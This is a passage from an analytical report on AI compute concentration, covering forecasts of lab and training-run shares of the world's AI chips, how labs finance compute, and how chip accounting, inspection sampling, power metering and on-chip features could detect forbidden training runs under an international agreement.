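| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, about 16 million operating |
| Leading lab's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e | about 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| xAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.5 million H100e | 0.6 million |
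| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known) |

Dean overestimated the starting stock of AI chips and underestimated its growth in 2025, expecting about 2.1-fold against a measured 2.9-fold. OpenAI's compute also grew faster than the 3.4-fold Dean expected. The two underestimates of growth nearly cancel when OpenAI's share is calculated. Its share of all chips sold rose from 5.6 to 8.7 percent, or about 1.6-fold, close to the 1.5-fold Dean expected. However, the estimates from OpenAI's cloud bills imply a rise of only about 1.1-fold, which weakens this agreement.

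If chip sales stay on their recent trend, the stock will pass 100 million H100e a few months before Dean's date. On Dean's path, the leading company has about 14 percent of the world's compute from April 2026 to March 2027. If no lab has more than 11 percent at the end of 2026, the leader's share will not have risen in a year, and it would have to rise by more than a third in 2027 to reach the bottom of Dean's range.

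### When two labs run out of headroom

The leading labs' compute can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips only until they use the whole stock. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave what it called a naïve illustration of how long that might take. It assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world stock triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching 27 percent after one year, 36 after two, 47 after three, 63 after four and 84 after five. During the sixth year, the two labs would need every AI chip in the world.

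These dates are very sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. The table starts from 20 percent in every row.

| Labs' yearly growth | World stock's yearly growth | Years until 40% | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold (Epoch AI's illustration) | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 3.4-fold | 2.25-fold (Dean's rates) | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 | 11 |

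Epoch AI had some evidence for fourfold growth in 2026. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, and newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's plans suggest slower growth afterwards. The company expected its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power use would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025.

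Once the labs can no longer raise their share of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total stock, so either their growth slows or chip production speeds up. For the stock to quadruple every year, the computing power of new chips would also have to quadruple every year. Chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective annually, and at that rate spending would have to roughly triple each year. Starting from the $1 trillion or so that Epoch AI supposes for 2027, spending would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, over 8 percent of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI says more cautiously that spending would have to more than double each year, and concludes that this is feasible only if AI itself dramatically accelerates economic growth.

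The labs' growth may slow well before they use all of the world's AI chips. Long-term contracts already commit much of the remaining capacity, and Google and Meta own about a third of the world's chips and have their own uses for those. Progress would continue after a slowdown, because even with flat spending the stock of computing power would grow for years as chips improved and old ones stayed in use.

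Epoch AI's illustration assumes that both growth rates stay constant for five years, based on about two years of data. If the labs' growth slowed to match that of the total chip stock while their combined share was still 25 or 30 percent, the cause would be something other than a lack of room to increase their share, such as money or existing contracts.

### Who takes the new chips

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two labs to get there faster. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about a third of the AI computing capacity added that year, and he expected them to take 40 to 50 percent in 2027. He estimated that the world would add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028.

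The estimate for 2026 is slightly high if other forecasters are right that each lab will end the year with 5 to 6 gigawatts. Together the labs would then have added 7 to 9 gigawatts, or between 22 and 29 percent of the 30 gigawatts. Patel also counts the Amazon chips that serve Anthropic's models to Amazon's customers, which Epoch AI leaves out of its main estimates.

If the labs took half of the new chips in a year, they would still hold less than half of all chips, because their share of the stock is an average of their shares of each year's additions, weighted by computing power. They had about 18 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. If they take 30 percent of the additions in 2026 and 45 percent in 2027, they will hold well under half at the start of 2028.

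If the world's operating AI chips had a capacity of about 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as OpenAI's ratio of power to computing implies, the two labs would need about 70 percent of the capacity added in 2028 to hold half of the total. Patel points out that a watt of new capacity does three to five times as much computing as a watt of the previous generation. Counting each watt added from 2026 onward as three watts of older capacity lowers the requirement only to about 65 percent.

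Patel says the two labs would need 70 to 80 percent of the AI computing capacity added in 2028 to reach 100 gigawatts between them that year, and that they could not buy it at anything near current prices. Capacity usually rents for $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. At that price almost anyone can make money by running a freely downloadable model, so the labs would have to pay perhaps $25 million to $50 million per megawatt a year to outbid everyone else.

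Leading AI labs may be able to outbid other buyers for computing capacity because they earn more from each chip. Anthropic's revenue has run as high as $50 million per megawatt, according to Patel, and a few buyers have already paid far above the usual price. SpaceX built data centers before it had customers for them, then sold capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. But most capacity is under contract before it is built, and Patel expects most of it to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

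He also listed developments that could prove his forecast wrong. If labs hold back their best models for safety reasons or because a government requires it, rivals would catch up, revenue per megawatt would fall, and the labs could no longer outbid other buyers. Restrictions on new data centers in states such as New York would cut supply and raise costs. Owners such as Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell so much capacity. The forecast would look doubtful if the two labs took less than 40 percent of the capacity added in 2027, or if their revenue per megawatt fell toward the rental price.

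### Whether the labs can pay

Spending data from the second half of 2026 are consistent with individual labs using a rising share of the world's AI chips. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its spending has grown fourfold a year, and OpenAI's has grown threefold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026.

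If the two labs' compute grew at these rates during 2026, they would end the year with about 10 million H100e. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold, to about 42 million, their share would be about 24 percent. If each dollar also bought the labs 30 percent more computing than the year before, as it has historically, their share would be about 31 percent. Epoch AI observed in May that rental prices had risen about 30 percent during the year, which favors the lower figure. Either way, their share would rise from 18 percent at about the pace of the headroom illustration or faster.

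Revenue pays for much of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two labs' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, after tripling in 2024 and growing more than fourfold in 2025. Demand does not appear to be the limit for now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model-generated text seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

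You and Bye note that if the labs' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so its growth must slow within that time unless AI transforms the economy. Growth may already have begun to slow, since the labs' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

Anthropic's third-quarter results support the same conclusion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, about 47 percent more than in the previous quarter, a pace that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. But *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a summary of the same securities filing by the Chinese business outlet Caijing, shows that computing and infrastructure cost 58 percent of revenue and that the company made an operating loss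 of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter. It spent $5 billion on short-term purchases of computing power. Patel's forecast requires paying a premium for chips at short notice, and doing so helped push Anthropic, the most successful bidder, into a loss.

The labs can also borrow, or have others borrow for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Other investors lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centers for the chips.

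Suppliers made most of this lending safer. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google made similar promises to the data centers' lenders. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest block of debt with Broadcom's guarantee and demanded 8.5 percent on the part without it. The unguaranteed part is also repaid last, so the guarantee accounts for only some of the difference.

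Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and the case study supports this for deals of its size. But by the time of its November filing, Anthropic had made about $895 billion in total purchase and lease commitments, roughly 18 times the debt in the case study and 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The financiers hope to extend their arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts for several labs through 2028, a fifth of the 100 gigawatts that Patel discussed for that year.

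The chip owners' finances are also strained. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Patel's firm expects AI to need about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, some $5 trillion of it borrowed, and Patel thinks this will raise interest rates for everyone. If the hyperscalers had difficulty refinancing their debt, the world's stock of AI chips would grow more slowly. The labs could still increase their share, but mainly by taking over capacity that others use now.

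### The largest single run

Forecasting the size of a training run also requires estimating what fraction of the lab's compute the run will use and how long it will last. Both are hard to predict, and forecasts of run size have been less accurate than forecasts of lab shares.

Dean expected the leading company to have 9 percent of the world's compute and to use 40 percent of that for a training run lasting from July 2025 to February 2026, so the run would use 3.6 percent of the world's compute. The runs before and after it in Dean's scenario use 2.4 to 5 percent. These shares are similar to those of the biggest known runs, which used 2 to 3 percent of operating chips on a given day. But the scenario's runs last eight months to a year, instead of two to four months, and reach 4 × 10^27 and then 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Dean called the forecast of how a lab would divide its compute a best guess. Epoch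 AI estimated that OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its R&D spending, which implies a far smaller share than 40 percent, although Dean's figure also covers training that never leads to a release.

Even so, no run in this aggressive scenario uses much more than 5 percent of the world's compute. The run's share falls after the peak because the company shifts more of its chips to experiments and generating training data.

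*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the computing speed of the systems used for the largest training runs grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. It compares the 24,000 chips used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer Nvidia Blackwell chips at a site built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. At 40 percent utilization, that site could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in a little over 100 days. Such a run would use about 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing in 2026, roughly three times Grok 4's share.

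Labs may not have used such clusters for a single run. Patel says that Anthropic pre-trained Mythos, its most capable model line, on less than 200 megawatts for about two months, and that the reinforcement learning that followed used even less at any one time. Two hundred megawatts of recent Nvidia chips is about 240,000 H100e. At 40 percent utilization, that puts an upper bound on the pre-training of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4. Patel says this is because labs find it hard to coordinate many clusters at once, and because generating more practice data does not always improve the model.

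Training runs cannot keep getting longer at the recent rate, which contributed about 1.7-fold a year to the growth in training compute. If a lab's clusters grow fourfold a year, it would finish any run longer than about nine months sooner by waiting for a larger cluster. The break-even length is 1 year divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth rate, which gives 8.7 months for fourfold growth and about 11 months for threefold. This assumes that the lab cannot add chips during the run and cares only about when it finishes. Runs that now take three or four months would reach the nine-month limit in two years or less if their length grew 1.7-fold a year.

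After that, a run could grow only as fast as the cluster it uses. Company-owned AI supercomputers have grown about 2.7-fold a year, almost the same as the world stock's recent growth of 2.6-fold a year. Run share would then stay about the same unless a lab used a larger part of its chips for one run. Patel thinks labs may do this because the boundary between research and training is blurring. He says a lab now spends about 10 percent of its compute on developing the model it releases. For a lab with 20 percent of the world's compute, that would be 2 percent of the world total, or four times the share of the largest runs of 2024 and 2025.

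In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined how electric power, chip production, training data and delays in communication between chips could limit training runs. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chips as the tightest limits. Starting from Grok 4's training run, a lab would have to triple the size of its runs each year to reach that level by the end of 2030. Such a run would use about 1.6 percent of the world's AI computing in 2030 if the world stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, or about 5 percent if the stock only doubled each year. The forecast concerns what suppliers could support, so smaller runs since then do not refute it. A shortage of power or chips that kept even a willing lab below the trend would refute it.

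### Pooling a country's chips

A government could raise a single developer's share by combining existing chips that companies now use separately. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a US program that spends a share of the economy similar to that spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. It estimates that the program could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, years ahead of the commercial trend.

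That run would need roughly 30 to 60 million H100e for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, depending on whether it used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. If the operating stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 108 million H100e at the end of 2027, so the project would occupy between a quarter and a half of the world's AI chips during the run. About 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, so the government could take enough chips, but doing so would stop much of what American labs and cloud companies do. The project would also have to train one model across many sites, which Patel describes as hard even for labs that want to do it.

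China has much less computing power to pool. It had about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, or some 1.6 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, which was roughly as much as OpenAI had. Dean expected China's total share to stay near 13 percent through 2027, but thought the part devoted to the most advanced AI would rise from about 2 percent of the world's compute to 12 percent as the country unified its efforts. Signs that Chinese companies were still training separate models on separate clusters at the end of 2027 would count against that forecast.

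Patel estimates that China has less than 10 percent of new capacity. The leading Chinese labs have 100 to 200 megawatts each, except ByteDance, which has much more. He expects Chinese production to rise quickly from 2028 and thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, though with domestic chips that might provide only as much compute as 20 gigawatts of American ones. On these figures, the leading American lab could have more compute in 2028 than all of China has in 2029, if nothing slows the American labs down.

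## Calculations of how a run's share affects detection

The largest known training runs have used 2 or 3 percent of the world's AI chips on a given day, and even aggressive forecasts for commercial labs stay close to 5 percent. An overseer who counts chips can rule out a secret run of that size only if the count misses fewer chips than the run would need.

### The margin of error

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above a certain size. To check for secret violations, an overseer adds up all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold and subtracts the ones it has located. Some chips remain unaccounted for because records are incomplete, owners resell chips and smugglers hide them. These missing chips, as a share of the world's stock, are the overseer's margin of error. If a forbidden run needs a smaller share than that, someone could be doing it on the missing chips.

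The formula for the size of a run, rearranged, gives the number of chips that a forbidden run would need, and so its share of the world stock:

share needed = chips needed ÷ world stock

Chip accounting alone can rule out a forbidden run only if the run would need a share of the world's chips larger than the accounting's margin of error. The world stock must include all chips sold, because a chip still in a warehouse could end up in a hidden data center.

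In an appendix to their study of verification, Baker and colleagues write that a compute limit's absolute size and its size relative to all AI compute both affect how practical it is to check. A small fraction of the total, they write, could fall "within the margin of error of verification mechanisms". They give no figures for the margin or the fraction.

### A run the size of Grok 4's

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, and 1 percent of that is 200,000. An H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit format. At 30 percent utilization, 200,000 of them perform 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run, used about the same amount. An overseer who had lost track of 1 percent of the world's chips could therefore not rule out a secret run as large as the largest known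 one.

The table repeats the calculation for a run ten times as large and a stock ten times as large.

| Run size | World stock | Chips needed for 100 days | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 20 million H100e | 200,000 | 1% |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 20 million H100e | 2 million | 10% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 200 million H100e | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 200 million H100e | 2 million | 1% |

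If the run and the stock both grow tenfold, the run's share stays the same and the run is equally hard to detect. An overseer with a 5 percent margin could rule out only the larger run in the smaller stock. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world stock would grow tenfold in about two and a half years. A limit fixed in FLOP would therefore get harder to check each year, even if nobody became better at hiding chips.

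This assumes that the number of missing chips grows along with the stock, which may not be true. If manufacturers reported the destination of every new chip, all the missing chips would date from before the reporting began, and their number would stay the same. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the overseer would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. The starting date would matter a great deal, because a 5 percent margin is 1 million chips in a stock of 20 million, but 2.6 million a year later, when the stock has grown to 52 million.

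The share needed also depends on how long a violator will wait. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 55,000 chips, or 0.27 percent of the stock, if it were spread over a year. A lab in a race would rarely accept such a delay, because a run started later on better chips would overtake its own. But an agreement that slowed everyone down would make long runs more attractive. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that under a strict agreement hardware would improve by 6 percent a year, algorithms by 50 percent and spending by 3 percent. The longest run worth starting would then last about two years. Parshall calculates that a violator could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in that time with roughly 20,000 H100s, a tenth of a percent of the stock. The chips would have to run continuously at about 80 percent of their peak speed. At 30 percent,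 the violator would need more than 50,000.

### How many chips might be missing

The best public figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who used Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100e to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The other 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million H100e, or 5 percent of the stock, unaccounted for.

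In 100 days at 30 percent utilization, a million chips could perform 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about five times as much as Grok 4's run. This is the most a violator could do with the missing chips, because they probably belong to many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide. However, splitting a run over several sites need not waste much computing. In Parshall's simulations, the loss is large only when there are many sites and they are short of both memory and bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. Forty such clusters would hold the 200,000 chips in the example.

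An overseer may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centers, which covered only sites it could confirm from public sources, had located about 15 percent of the world's chips. An overseer with access to manufacturers' delivery records and customers' premises should locate many more. But governments may refuse to open military data centers, and the estimate of the world total is uncertain. If manufacturers had sold 5 percent more chips than Epoch AI calculates, another million would be unaccounted for and would not appear in any of these figures. These calculations cannot show whether the margin that governments could achieve is above 5 percent or well below it.

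The limits proposed in draft agreements are low compared with this margin. Koopmanschap and Barten list four drafts that forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A violator training for 100 days at 30 percent utilization would need about 390,000 chips, or 1.9 percent of the stock, to reach the highest limit. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 3,900 chips (0.02 percent), and 10^24 would take 390. With a million chips missing, chip accounting alone could not enforce any of these limits.

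Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, reaches a similar conclusion about older chips. Manufacturers sold hundreds of thousands of them without the security features that monitoring would require, and governments may be unable to find them. Because of these chips, an overseer can't reliably detect runs below a certain size. Shavit expects this limit to matter less as newer chips replace the older ones.

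### Sampling the chips on the list

The run's share also matters for the chips that the overseer does know about, because it determines how many of them inspectors must check. Suppose every chip keeps a record of its work that an inspector can read. If a forbidden run uses 1 percent of the chips, each randomly chosen chip has a 1 percent chance of being one of them. The chance that 230 such chips all miss the run is 0.99^230, or about 10 percent, so 230 inspections give a 90 percent chance of catching it. In general:

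inspections needed ≈ 2.3 ÷ the run's share of the listed chips

Detecting a run that used 0.1 percent of the chips would take about 2,300 inspections, and detecting one that used 10 percent would take 22. In the formula, the number of chips in the world matters only through the run's share.

Shavit's full equation also allows for chips that happened to record nothing, and his results show the same pattern. With 10 million H100s in the world, inspectors would have to check about 6,000 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. They would need only about 60 checks if the world had 100,000 H100s, or if it still had 10 million but the run were a hundred times as large. For a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 230 inspectors, fewer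 than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, had in 2021.

A small share therefore makes sampling more expensive, but the expense looks bearable for runs at today's scale. Sampling does not help with chips missing from the list. Several owners could also each lend a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit recommends that an international overseer sample the world's chips as if they had one owner.

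Power meters and similar instruments have a margin of error too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that a power meter could not exclude hidden work equal to between 5.9 and 116 percent of a machine's declared capacity, depending on what else the overseer can check. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format.)

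### Fewer parties to watch, or a run that stands out

People who say that concentration makes AI easier to oversee may mean one of two things. One is that an overseer has fewer parties to watch when a few labs use most of the chips or a few owners hold them. The other is that a forbidden run stands out, wherever it takes place, when it would need a large part of the world's chips. Lab share and owner share measure the first kind of concentration, and run share measures the second. Run share can change while lab share and owner share stay the same, and vice versa.

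Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that tracking is easier because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Barnett adds that the untracked chips may still be enough for a large training run.

Suppose the five largest labs use 40 percent of a stock of 20 million H100e, and a forbidden run needs 1 percent of the stock. The other 12 million H100e could support 60 such runs. If the labs' share rose to 80 percent, the remaining 4 million could still support 20. Watching the labs would be enough to exclude a forbidden run only if their share passed 99 percent. Most of the remaining chips would have known owners and ordinary uses, but the overseer would still have to check them.

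Growth in the world's stock of chips can cancel even this gain. If the labs held 80 percent of a stock that had grown to 100 million H100e, 20 million H100e would remain outside the labs, as much as existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Those chips could support 100 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

A higher lab share can also make a forbidden run harder to notice inside the lab. A run on 200,000 H100e uses 10 percent of a lab's capacity if the lab has 2 million H100e, and 5 percent if it has 4 million. In Kimpson and colleagues' best case, power meters can detect a run that uses as little as 5.9 percent of capacity. An overseer could therefore detect the run at the smaller lab but might miss it at the larger one, even though its size and share of the world's chips are the same.

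A run's share of the world's compute rises when a developer puts more of its chips into that run. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* has the largest run using up to 5 percent of the world's compute, about the same as Koopmanschap and Barten's rough margin. A government project that pooled American chips might use a quarter to a half of the world's AI chips, and nobody could hide a run of that size among a few percent of missing chips. But the difficulty of detection depends on the smallest run that the rule forbids. The legal runs of the leading labs could grow to 10 percent of the world's compute without making a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP any easier to find.

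If a rule forbade only training runs larger than any so far, its compute limit would rise as the leading labs' runs grew. The share of the world's AI chips needed to break it would then fall only if those runs grew more slowly than the total stock of chips. A rule meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability can't have a rising limit, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling.

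### Why a fixed ability needs a smaller share each year

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. A developer's money buys a number of FLOP, at a rate that depends on the price of hardware. The FLOP then produce a level of performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms. Both rates improve over time, which has two consequences:

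- The access effect: reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it.
- The performance effect: a developer who spends the same amount each year gets a better model each year.

Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The improvements that lowered this cost also let the largest developers train models that nobody had been able to train before. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous ability first, and that smaller developers will reach it later.

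How long a smaller developer takes to match the leader's present model depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing. Each dollar then goes 3.9 times as far as it did a year earlier. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's present model after about 1.7 years, and one with a hundredth of the budget after about 3.4 years. By then the leader would have improved its own model too, probably by more than the others, because leaders have also raised their spending much faster. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

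Better algorithms and cheaper hardware both reduce the share of the world's chips needed for a given ability. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP required, and so the number of H100e. Cheaper hardware leaves that number unchanged but lets the world buy more chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year while the world's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, the share needed falls 7.8-fold a year. An ability that needs 1 percent of the world's chips today would need 0.13 percent after one year and 0.016 percent after two.

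The largest runs' share of the stock could instead rise. If these runs resumed their earlier fivefold yearly growth, the successors of a run that uses 1 percent of the stock today would use about 3.7 percent after two years.

For this reason Pilz, Heim and Brown support oversight of large clusters but expect it to work only for a time. In the longer 2023 version of their paper, they argue that watching the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks as long as only those users can create them. They expect regulating the training of dangerous models to become harder as access spreads, and they want governments to use the delay before others gain access to prepare defenses.

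### How fast algorithms improve

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe their model as conceptual and do not estimate how steep the trends are. Later estimates all indicate that the compute needed for a given ability is falling, but they differ widely on how fast.

An influential 2024 study found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to regulate AI when people use it, puts the rate at roughly threefold a year on the most demanding tests. Barnett cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models of similar ability and finds reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. It has few data points and calls this method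 quite unreliable.

The table starts from a capability that needs 200,000 H100e, or 1 percent of a world stock of 20 million, for 100 days, and assumes the stock grows 2.6-fold a year. The last column uses 10,000 H100e because Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can still find most undisguised data centers of that size, but that smaller ones quickly become hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

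| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Chips needed after two years | Share needed after two years | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50,000 | 0.04% | 4.3 |
| 3-fold | 22,000 | 0.02% | 2.7 |
| 6-fold | 5,600 | 0.004% | 1.7 |
| 10-fold | 2,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 |
| 60-fold | 56 | under 0.0001% | 0.7 |

Every estimate supports the argument that training an AI to a fixed level of ability takes a shrinking share of the world's AI chips over time. Estimates of how long this leaves governments to act range from less than a year to more than four years.

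Even the lower rates may overstate how fast algorithms would improve for a small, secret project. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may result from growing compute budgets. It estimates that most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 could come from the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs. If this is right, a violator with a small cluster would gain less from new algorithms than the table implies, and an agreement that stopped training runs from growing would also slow algorithmic progress. Because the evidence involves extrapolating from experiments, it lowers confidence in the faster rates but isn't strong enough to replace them.

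Secrecy would also slow a violator down. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that leading labs publish fewer of their methods than they used to, so new algorithms reach outsiders later, through leaks, employees who change jobs, or independent discovery. At Parshall's assumed rate of 50 percent a year under a strict agreement, it would take more than seven years for 10,000 chips to be enough.

### What a run of a given size can produce

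The calculations count FLOP, but rules usually aim to keep models from gaining certain abilities, and the size of a run is only a rough guide to those. *Beyond Training* argues that developers can bring models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to the level of the most advanced ones by using more compute when the model answers, for example by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. Running a model this way may still require a large cluster. Barnett points out that if dangerous uses take a lot of compute, they may be possible only in data centers that overseers already monitor.

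A developer can also start from an existing model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adapting a trained model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to pre-train it. One percent of Grok 4's run is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 2,000 chips, or 0.01 percent of the stock, 100 days. A developer can also stay under a limit by training a small model on a larger one's outputs. And if a developer publishes a model's parameters or a thief steals them, others get its abilities without any training.

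Shavit thinks that missing a run less than twice the permitted size may have limited consequences, because performance improves slowly as compute grows. But current margins of error could let much larger violations go undetected. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, someone who controlled a million missing chips could use 26 times that much compute in 100 days.

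## Studies of how an agreement on AI chips could be verified

Counting chips alone cannot enforce the limits in draft agreements, because the count may miss more chips than a forbidden training run would need. An overseer would also have to check what the counted chips are doing and search for the missing ones. Most studies of how to do this describe equipment that nobody has built. In 2026 researchers began testing parts of it, mainly on single chips.

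Three documents cover the whole problem. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the policy research organization RAND, reviewed published work and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security and hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also reviews the literature and draws on discussions with experts. Scher and three colleagues then wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with a commentary. Scher's two documents come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. None of the three documents reports an experiment, so their estimates of what would work are expert judgments.

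### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the uses of chips that a party has declared and searching for uses it has not declared. Organizations that own or use thousands of AI chips would report their large clusters and what they did with them, including the models, data and code involved. The overseer would then have four questions to answer. Suppose that Alder, the invented lab with 1.5 million rented chips, declares that it used 200,000 of them to train a model for three months.

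| Kind of use | Question | In Alder's case |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Is the declaration accurate? | Did the declared code and data really produce this model? |
| Declared | Does the declared work obey the rules? | Did the model pass any safety test it needed before release? |
| Undeclared | Did known data centers do other work? | Did the remaining 1.3 million chips train a second model? |
| Undeclared | Are there unknown data centers? | Does Alder, or anyone else, have chips that nobody reported? |

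A violator needs to get past only one of these checks, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check. When the world's chips sit in a few large sites, the overseer has fewer buildings to equip and guard. This makes every check on known data centers easier, but it helps much less with checks for unknown ones.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. Three rely on technology (features of the chips, network taps and sensors) and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies).

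### Features built into chips

AI chips could help verify how they are used. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting without approved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. With both features, a chip could sign a record of the code and data that produced each model, and an overseer could test a model without being able to copy it. To deal with unknown data centers, manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive approval. A hostile party could abuse the power to withhold approval, so one proposal is to require approval from several parties.

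Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute used some of these features to run safety evaluations confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot addressed only whether a declared model passes a test, and Anthropic was cooperating.

Nobody has shown that the features would withstand a government determined to defeat them. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' hardware security several times, and that chipmakers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion, and by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold five times as much computing power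 as those chips provide.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location, in which trusted servers at known places exchange messages with the chip and time its replies. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's message must be within about 200 kilometers of that server. Developing the software would cost less than $1 million, and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it can confirm the location of declared chips but cannot search for others.

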